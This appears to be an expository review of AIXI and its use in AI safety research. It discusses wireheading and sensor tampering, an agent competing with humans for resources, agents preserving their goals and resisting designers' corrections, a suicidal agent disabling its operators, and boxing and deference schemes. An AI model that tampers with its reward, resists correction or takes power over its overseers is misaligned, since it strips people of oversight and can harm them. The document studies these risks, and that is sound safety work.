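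In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter let the agent learn its utility function by treating rewards as evidence about it. Learning alone does not prevent wireheading, as a version of their chess example shows. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to the true utility function, under which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which a loss is worth +1. Both value a neutral position at 0. The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report +1. Since a reward of +1 after a loss is possible only under the second function, the rigged report makes the agent certain that losing is good. It therefore values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

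Their solution restricts the agent's actions. The agent has two ways to calculate the probability of a reward in a given state. One predicts what its sensor will report, and the other uses its current beliefs about the utility function. An action is allowed only if the two agree in every state it might lead to. With the rigged sensor, the probability of a +1 reward after a loss is 1 by the first method and 1/3 by the second, so the action is forbidden. A loss with an unrigged sensor is allowed but is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

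Everitt and Hutter prove that this works in general. If the two probabilities are equal, the agent can't expect an action to shift its beliefs about the utility function in any particular direction, although the reward it then sees may well change them. The value of an action is then the expected utility of the resulting state under the agent's present beliefs, and no longer depends on the reported reward. In a small simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a rigged sensor. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor.

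The proof shows that the agent has no incentive to wirehead, but the agent could still do so by accident. Suppose the two utility functions were equally likely. An action that reversed the sign of the reward would then pass the test, because +1 and −1 were already equally probable, and the agent would learn the opposite of the truth. The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires the two probabilities to agree whenever the sensor is accurate. In the simulation, Everitt and Hutter achieved this by calibrating the agent on states where they knew the sensor was accurate. They leave open how to do it in general.

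### From wireheading to a contest for resources

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in a 2022 paper that a wireheading agent would be dangerous. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the argument using the example of an agent that receives a reward when its camera detects a human smile. The agent can't tell from its experience whether the reward comes from the smile or from the state of the camera. It can find out by gluing a photograph of a smiling person to the lens.

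Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how probable the agent considers the camera hypothesis. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step honestly, and the photograph would yield 1 per step if the hypothesis is true and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.95, success gains the agent an extra 0.4 × 20 = 8 in total, and failure loses it 0.6 once. The agent will therefore try the photograph if it gives the hypothesis a probability above about 7%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to about 1.5%. This assumes a failed test does no lasting harm. A prior that predicted permanent harm could keep AIXI from ever touching the camera, as with the levers.

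Once the photograph works, the agent's remaining concern is that something might remove it. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that more energy can always reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans" will damage the camera. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. According to the University of Oxford, it takes further assumptions to conclude that the agent would win and leave people without the energy to grow food.

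Hutter's talk suggests that the question is still open for AIXI itself. He conjectured that a wireheaded agent would still preserve itself and acquire resources, and invited doctoral students to prove or disprove this. Ring and Orseau's survival result supports the conjecture in one special case. However, an agent might change itself so thoroughly that it no longer cares whether it is shut down.

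A separate objection is that a trained system may not pursue reward. The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* covers this question. The objection doesn't affect AIXI, which maximises reward by definition, but a neural network trained with rewards could end up with some other aim, and the argument would then not apply to it directly.

### Changing its own goals

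An agent with access to its own code could also change its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied an agent that can replace its policy or its utility function at every step. They found that its choice to do so depends on how it values the future.

| Way of valuing the future | Utility function used to judge later events | Policy expected to choose later actions | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
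|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or future | Encourages it | Cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have then | Discourages harmful changes | Resists correction |

Suppose a chess agent wins 60% of its games and values a win at 1. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It would then no longer care which moves it made, and would win perhaps 5% of its games. The hedonistic agent compares 1 per game with 0.6 and makes the change. The realistic agent compares 0.05 with 0.6 and refuses. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing as it does now, so it expects 0.6 either way and may make the change. AIXI is closest to the ignorant type, because it models its environment as something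 separate that can't alter the agent.

By the theorem for realistic agents, if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will choose equally good actions in the situations it actually reaches. At each step of the proof, a replacement that would act worse after some possible percept has a lower expected value by the agent's present standards, so an optimal policy won't select it. Hibbard had already shown that an agent will keep its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition. This matters for safety because their result covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties.

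The result assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It also implies that the agent will preserve its original goal, even if that goal is a bad one. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned more, the agent may remove its own ability to learn. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility. The theorem doesn't rule out wireheading either, because an agent whose goal is to receive high rewards can keep that goal and still tamper with the sensor.

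### Death as missing probability

The probabilities that the universal mixture assigns to the next percept can sum to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. A policy needs a percept to choose the next action, so if none arrives, the interaction ends.

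For an agent that maximises value, death is provably equivalent to entering a state with zero reward forever. Death therefore has a value of 0, even though nobody chose that number. Suppose an agent can survive for ten more steps at a reward of 0.6 each. Survival is worth 6, so the agent avoids death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, survival is worth −4 and the agent prefers death. Such a shift would normally not affect the agent's choices, because it would lower the value of every future equally, but here it leaves the value of death at 0. Designers can remove the effect by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward with the others.

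Martin and colleagues suggest using the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would do its work while too weak to end its own existence, then shut itself down once it became capable enough. This relies on the agent's own incentives, whereas most tripwires need an explicit condition that a clever agent might get around. Hutter presented the idea favourably in his talk.

However, the agent has an incentive to make sure it stays off. If its operators would probably repair and restart it, it might first disable them or destroy the equipment they would need. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem. Their theorems about seeking and avoiding death also assume that the agent already knows its environment.

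AIXI learns about its environment from experience, and each step it survives lowers its estimate of the risk of death, even if the actual risk hasn't changed. Suppose that AIXI gives equal probability to a world with a 10% chance of death per step and to an otherwise identical world with none. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.9. After 20 steps the dangerous world has a probability of about 11%, and AIXI's estimate of the risk per step has fallen from 5% to about 1%, even if the dangerous world is the real one and the risk is still 10%. Only the agent's death could correct the estimate, and it can't learn from that. AIXI can still keep believing that actions it hasn't tried are deadly. If it never jumps off a cliff, surviving doesn't reduce its belief that jumping would kill it.

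All this depends on reading the missing probability as death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter propose that reading it as ignorance is just as natural. On this reading, a program that stops printing has failed to predict what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that such failures coincide with a real chance of dying. Their approach builds on suggestions in the 2024 textbook for including finite sequences in the theory.

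On this reading, the agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible futures and uses the one with the lowest expected utility, which is calculated with the Choquet integral. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the worst future has zero reward forever, and the result is the same as before. But if we subtract 1 from every reward, the worst future has a reward of −1 at each step. Over ten steps that future is worth −10, so the agent prefers survival, which is worth −4. The agent is then no longer suicidal, so the proposed safety device doesn't work.

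The two readings can also differ when all rewards are positive. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always yields a reward of 1, while action 2 either yields 2 or ends the interaction, with equal probability. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t). Always choosing action 1 is worth 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 if the ending is death. If the ending is ignorance, action 2 is worth 4/3, because even the worst future gives the minimum reward of 1 per step. An agent that treated death as ignorance could therefore take a fatal risk. Wyeth and Hutter note that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and they leave open whether a better rule exists.

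### Pessimism and short horizons

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proposes a cautious agent to address the danger of exploration. The agent keeps its most probable hypotheses, up to a chosen total probability, and judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. On its own, such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the action.

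In the lever example, the pessimistic agent stays with the left lever, which gives a reward of 0.5, because under one of its hypotheses the right lever leads to zero reward forever. If the mentor pulls the right lever and receives 1, this refutes the hypothesis and the agent can pull the right lever too. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while its probability of asking for help falls to zero. Under an assumption about its hypotheses, a sufficiently pessimistic agent also has a high probability of never causing a kind of event that has not happened before. Tampering with the reward would be such an event if it had never occurred. The agent's designers don't have to list the bad events in advance.

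The protection depends on the mentor. A mentor who does something harmful sets a precedent for it, and one who never pulls the right lever may leave the agent at 0.5 forever. The guarantee covers only the mentor's level of performance, which is a serious limitation if the agent is meant to do what people can't.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), by Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter, describes BoMAI, an agent that works with a human operator in a sealed room and tries to maximize only its reward in the current episode. The episode ends when the operator opens the door, so the agent could affect the outside world only after its last reward of the episode and would gain nothing from power there. The paper proves that the agent eventually has no incentive to seek such power, but this does not protect against mistakes the agent makes while still learning how the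 room works.

An agent with a short horizon can still do nontrivial work. A comment in the forum thread *Can you give some intuitions about why the system uses a human* suggests sending in an eminent cancer researcher to ask the agent for a research proposal. The researcher could test the proposal outside and, if it failed, return for another episode knowing more. The commenter would also ask the agent how to make a safe AGI without such limits, and in the next episode ask why that plan would fail.

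The reward depends on what the operator thinks of a proposal before leaving, so the agent has a reason to make the proposal persuasive, whether or not it would work. The argument also requires that the agent cannot influence its reward through the outside world before the door opens. The commenter therefore calls for renewed attention to whether the box is really impermeable.

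## Reception and use in safety research

People close to the subject have welcomed the book, but it has had little independent scrutiny. The publisher's page carries four endorsements, none of them about a particular result. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and wrote his doctorate under Hutter, recommends the book to anyone who wonders whether mathematics can define superintelligence. Jürgen Schmidhuber praises the book's quality and its authors; he is scientific director of IDSIA, the Swiss AI institute where Hutter spent six years from 2000. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville calls it "seminal work". Alan Dix of Swansea University expects its theoretical depth to help researchers, advanced practitioners and students "at an appropriate level".

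Hutter and colleagues list the same endorsements as "Critics' Reviews" on their page, and no independent review seems to have appeared in an academic journal. Hutter's earlier monograph did get a review, which is on his website. The reviewer judged in April 2005 that, as far as they could check, Hutter had derived an agent that behaves optimally in any environment. In 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that this claim was too strong, so an outside review of the new book's chapter on optimality would be especially useful.

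Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason, announced the book on LessWrong, where readers discussed it. The announcement dates from 11 May 2024, according to the site's *AIXI* page. Altair found the older book well organised but very dense, and he welcomed an introductory one, though he doubted that it would contain new results. He also had reservations about AIXI, because it is not part of the world it models and because reinforcement learning may be the wrong way to think about agents.

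One commenter, who had just submitted a paper with Hutter, recommended the textbook as a first introduction to AIXI and found it much more readable than its predecessor, though slightly less detailed in some definitions. Another most liked that a fully formal model of an agent exists at all, because later work can build on it despite its big problems.

### How researchers use the book

*AIT&ML Community Hub (live now)* (Hutter, 2025) announced a website for people interested in Solomonoff induction and AIXI, two days before a symposium on related topics at Imperial College London. In August, *Launching new AIXI research community website + reading group(s)* (Wyeth, 2025) invited AI safety researchers to join the site. Boumediene Hamzi, one of the symposium's organisers, planned to run a reading group on the textbook. Hutter also wanted the site to connect students with other senior researchers,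 since more people apply to work with him than he can supervise.

The book's most prominent use is in *From AGI to ASI*, the 2026 Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level. Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to reduce uncertainty about superintelligence. One is to extrapolate from today's systems, which fails if superintelligence turns out to be very different from them. The other is to start from a theoretical upper limit, for which they use AIXI. They require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years, and they place AIXI above that level. They refer readers to the textbook for a full treatment of the theory and its open problems.

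Hutter, Legg, Orseau and Wyeth are among the report's fourteen authors, so its citation of the book is weak evidence of influence outside this group. The report also concedes that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but does not explain how to build a good one.

The book has also influenced research in smaller, more specific ways. Li and Teng take an inequality from it, and Wyeth and Hutter develop its suggestions about finite sequences. However, most of the debate about whether AIXI is relevant to safety began before the book or draws on other papers.

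### An agent outside its world

AIXI's formula separates the agent from its environment, and only actions and percepts pass between them. A program in AIXI's mixture can describe a robot's body, its camera and even its chips, but the program receives AIXI's actions as input from outside. The formula also assumes that AIXI will choose the best action at every later step, whatever happens to the chips.

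Rob Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, developed this objection from arguments by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose a robot running an approximation of AIXI can drop an anvil on its own computer. If all its experience comes from a laboratory, it will probably predict that it will still see the laboratory after dropping the anvil. If it has learned that dirt on its camera lens blurs the picture, it might even predict a clearer view once the camera is gone.

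A robot's trainers could punish it whenever it approaches something dangerous. Bensinger doubts that this would be reliable, because the robot would learn which dangers its trainers notice and that punishments stop when nobody is near the button. It might also decide that a danger is worth the punishment. Suppose it loses 3 points for approaching a cliff edge and sees a 5% chance of an extra 100 points at the bottom. If it doesn't count its own destruction as a loss, it jumps, because the expected gain is 5 − 3 = 2 points.

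AIXI can account for its own death to some extent. An AIXI specialist who replied anonymously pointed out that ceasing to observe is no different in practice from seeing only black and receiving a fixed reward, which can be the worst possible. AIXI's hypotheses already include programs that produce this outcome after the anvil falls. Martin and colleagues later interpreted missing probability as death, with a similar result. Damage that leaves the agent running but makes it reason badly is harder to handle, because the formula does not allow for a future AIXI that chooses wrongly.

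Nate Soares raised this case in the discussion under *Failures of an embodied AIXI* (2014), which concerns AIXItl, the version with limits on program length and running time. AIXItl might notice that the contents of its memory chips match its calculations, but Soares says it would not "pay a penny" to protect them from a cosmic ray, because it assumes it will keep calculating correctly. It would also do badly in a negotiation where the other side can read its code and wants a commitment written into it. AIXItl can make promises through its actions, but it has no concept of its code as something others can inspect.

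One could connect AIXItl's output to its program memory, so that its actions rewrite its code. Soares replied that the result would no longer be AIXItl, and that the new program might not even contain a model of its environment. A commenter suggested running each new program to completion and then restoring AIXItl from a backup. This would let AIXItl change what the machine does without destroying itself, but AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it could die, and it would have no control over the backup. Soares claimed only that AIXItl would not be an ideal agent even if someone could build it.

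In January 2025 Cole Wyeth replied on LessWrong to nearly every common criticism of AIXI. He accepted that AIXI is separate from its environment but argued that it can learn about damage indirectly. Suppose AIXI controls a robot, and a blow to its computer makes the robot's arm do something AIXI did not choose. AIXI can then learn that the environment affects whether the robot carries out its choices, and avoid such blows if they reduce its reward. This works only if the robot survives some minor damage before something like a falling anvil destroys it.

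Wyeth thinks that negotiations over exposed code almost never happen. A patient whose doctor offered treatment only if a brain scan showed a certain pattern would do no better than AIXI. He also points out that people survived for thousands of years while believing that the mind was separate from the body, and that the standard training of language models does not address the problem either. The comparison with people is only partly reassuring, because evolution gave them pain, and a robot would need some equivalent. Wyeth concedes that the original AIXI does not cover self-improving AI. His post originally claimed to rebut almost all criticisms. He has since called that claim a drastic overstatement, and now considers many of the criticisms roughly correct but not formal enough.

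In his series of posts, *AIXI Agent foundations*, he proposes to make these criticisms rigorous with the theory's own tools. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to prove that the failures occur, mainly in a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the same idea to construct an embedded agent. The agent's hypotheses are whole universes rather than environments, and each universe contains the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. Because the agent is also uncertain about its own behaviour, its actions are evidence about what similar agents will do.

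This matters when two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. An ordinary agent treats the other's choice as fixed and defects, since defecting earns it 2 more points if the other cooperates and 1 more if the other defects. An embedded agent might believe there is a 90% chance that the other's choice will match its own. Cooperating is then worth an expected 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points and defecting 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so it cooperates. With these payoffs, it will cooperate whenever it considers a match more than about 71% likely.

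Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory, and many reject it because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and his co-authors argue that it suits an agent that is part of its world. The simplicity prior also favours universes with similar agents. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two copies of it takes only slightly more, because one description serves for both. Describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000.

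The paper proves that if the true universe is among the hypotheses (the grain-of-truth condition), the agents' play converges to an approximate equilibrium in which each responds well to its own beliefs. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because it depends on those beliefs. The construction uses reflective oracles to meet the condition, so no computer can run the agent exactly. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless consider the construction an answer to both AIXI's separation from its world and its inability to model other agents like itself.

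### Whether real systems resemble AIXI

The other main objection is that theorems about AIXI may not apply to the AI systems people build. Developers train a large neural network to predict text and then adjust it with reinforcement learning, rather than searching over all programs. Defenders reply that a sufficiently good predictor can do most of what AIXI does.

The first part of the argument concerns planning. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), define an agent called Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own actions. AIXI works out the best action for every situation it might later reach. Self-AIXI instead keeps a Bayesian mixture ζ over policies, next to the usual mixture ξ over environments, and updates it on the actions it takes. The value of taking action a after history h is

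Q(h, a) = Σ_π ω(π | h) Σ_ν w(ν | h) Q_π,ν(h, a),

where ω and w are the current weights of policies and environments, and Q_π,ν is the expected discounted reward in environment ν if the agent takes a now and follows π afterwards. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value. Since this is at least as good as what ζ predicted, the agent slightly improves on its expected behaviour. It then learns to predict the improvement, and can improve on that.

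Catt and colleagues prove that, in expectation, Self-AIXI's value converges to AIXI's. The proof assumes that the agent is not much worse at judging situations it avoids than those it enters, which they conjecture is true outside some exotic cases. Suppose that in every round door A gives a reward of 0.6, while door B leads to a room with two buttons that give rewards of 1 and 0. AIXI values door B at 1 because it plans to press the better button. If Self-AIXI predicts that it is equally likely to press either button, it values door B at 0.5, so it always takes door A and never learns that it would have chosen correctly. If it had started with a 70% prediction for the better button, it would have entered the room, pressed that button and become more confident that it would choose correctly.

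The proof also requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among those in its mixture. Catt and colleagues leave a full study of suitable policy classes to future work.

They tested the idea by comparing an approximation of Self-AIXI with an approximation of AIXI that relied on planning alone. Both used context tree weighting for prediction and Monte Carlo tree search to estimate the values of actions. The Self-AIXI version did better in three of the five environments and equally well in the other two. These results suggest that an agent that learns its own policy can do better than one that only plans, at least at small scale. The experiment used neither neural networks nor text, so it is not evidence that large language models behave like AIXI.

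The second part of the argument concerns prediction. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Jordi Grau-Moya and co-authors for the claim that ordinary training could in principle produce a universal predictor. Developers train a language model to minimise its log loss on the next symbol. If the training sequences come from many sources, with source ν supplying a share w_ν, the model's expected log loss is an unavoidable amount plus its KL divergence from the Bayesian mixture of those sources. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's predictions match the mixture's.

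The three coins from the book's theory of prediction illustrate this. If half the training sequences came from the fair coin and a quarter from each of the others, a network that minimised its loss would predict heads with probability 0.9 after seeing three heads. It would do so without storing a list of coins or explicitly applying Bayes' rule. If the sources were all computable ones, weighted by simplicity, the target of the same training would be Solomonoff's mixture.

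Citing Self-AIXI and a 2026 paper by Kim and Lee, Genewein and colleagues argue that a large pretrained model with added planning could go quite far towards general intelligence. They describe the arguments as neither complete nor conclusive. Today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning, and it is unclear how closely the software that turns them into agents matches AIXI's planning. Another reason for caution is Li and Teng's result that a small average error can hide large errors in complex environments.

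Genewein and colleagues point out that comparing AIXI with a finished language model is also misleading. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its counterpart is the network's architecture and training method. To compare AIXI with a trained model, one would first have to give it the same training data. A specialised system could still do better on a particular set of tests, but AIXI would eventually outperform it as the range of tasks widened.

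Wyeth's *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* argues that the theory of AIXI gives researchers a realistic picture of what they can control. They can obtain predictions from a pretrained model and choose its rewards, but cannot read most of what happens inside it. Wyeth acknowledges that reinforcement learning produces behaviour without showing any explicit plan, so researchers may still have less access than the theory assumes.

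A commenter objected that AIXI is "blind to inner alignment", the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal its designers trained it for. AIXI has its goal by definition. The respondent argued that a system trained for reward on a very wide range of tasks should keep seeking reward in new situations. If a change of date could suddenly alter the system's goal, one might equally expect it to break the system's abilities. This is a good answer to worries about goals that change arbitrarily, but it is less convincing against a simple wrong goal that happened to earn the same reward throughout training. The respondent admitted to still being confused about the question.

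### AIXI Labs

In 2026 Wyeth, Hutter and Aram Ebtekar set up AIXI Labs, a London non-profit, to test such ideas on real systems. It has grants from the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute and from AISTOF, a fund for AI safety work. It aims to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and to develop safeguards. Its founders expect that if alignment is very hard, ordinary science would eventually produce a solid case for pausing AI development, and they hope to make that case sooner.

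Their work on safeguards draws mainly on Michael Cohen's papers about cautious variants of AIXI, such as the pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor. They plan to prove safety properties for idealised agents first, then apply the most promising methods to agents built on language models. One planned system, MC-AIXI-LLM, would roughly follow the design of MC-AIXI-CTW but include language models.

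Safety researchers also want to study traps, and an agent preventing its own correction could be an example. The standard theory of reinforcement learning often assumes there are no traps, but AIXI's hypotheses include environments that have them, which is an advantage for studying them.

AIXI Labs was still planning the experiments when it advertised for research scientists. According to the advertisement, new staff would build its capacity for experiments almost from scratch, test whether language-model agents show the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour that the theory predicts, and report where the safeguards fail as well as where they work. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board also lists quarterly research fellowships with stipends of roughly £5,000 to £10,000.

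Some readers of the announcement worried that the research could help people build more dangerous AI. A member of the team answered that AIXI Labs would not advocate training language models to be more like AIXI, and would more likely argue against it. Another reply acknowledged that the concern had some basis, since some people who had thought a lot about AIXI went on to important roles at leading AI companies, and a startup called Q Labs wants to build AIXI. It added that engineers usually develop new capabilities before anyone explains them.

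A more basic criticism concerned the founders' belief that agents trained by reinforcement over long periods approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. The founders say this needs a more rigorous argument. The critic found it plausible that someone could define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but saw little reason to expect systems trained by today's methods to do so. AIXI maximises the reward it receives, whereas developers use reward as a signal of what they want and change their training methods when the signal stops working.

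The critic therefore thinks that AI development looks more like an assistance game, in which a machine tries to help a person but has to infer the goal from the person's behaviour. If someone presses a button when a room is clean, a reward maximiser tries to get the button pressed. A machine playing an assistance game treats the press as evidence that the room is clean, so it would learn nothing from forging one. On this view, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's conclusion that advanced agents will interfere with their rewards is unsurprising, because the agents they describe don't treat reward as evidence of a person's goal.

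The difference is smaller than it appears, because Everitt and Hutter's value-learning agent already treats rewards as evidence about its goal. That agent still needed a restriction on its actions to stop it from manipulating the evidence. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* separately objects that assistance games take for granted who the person is. A real machine receives signals through a keyboard or a sensor and has to work out whose wishes they express.

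The critic still considered the mathematics behind AIXI a good set of tools. The critic suggested that the founders could make their case by describing a series of agents that starts with today's training methods and gets steadily better at assistance games, until one suddenly stops responding to what people want and behaves like AIXI.
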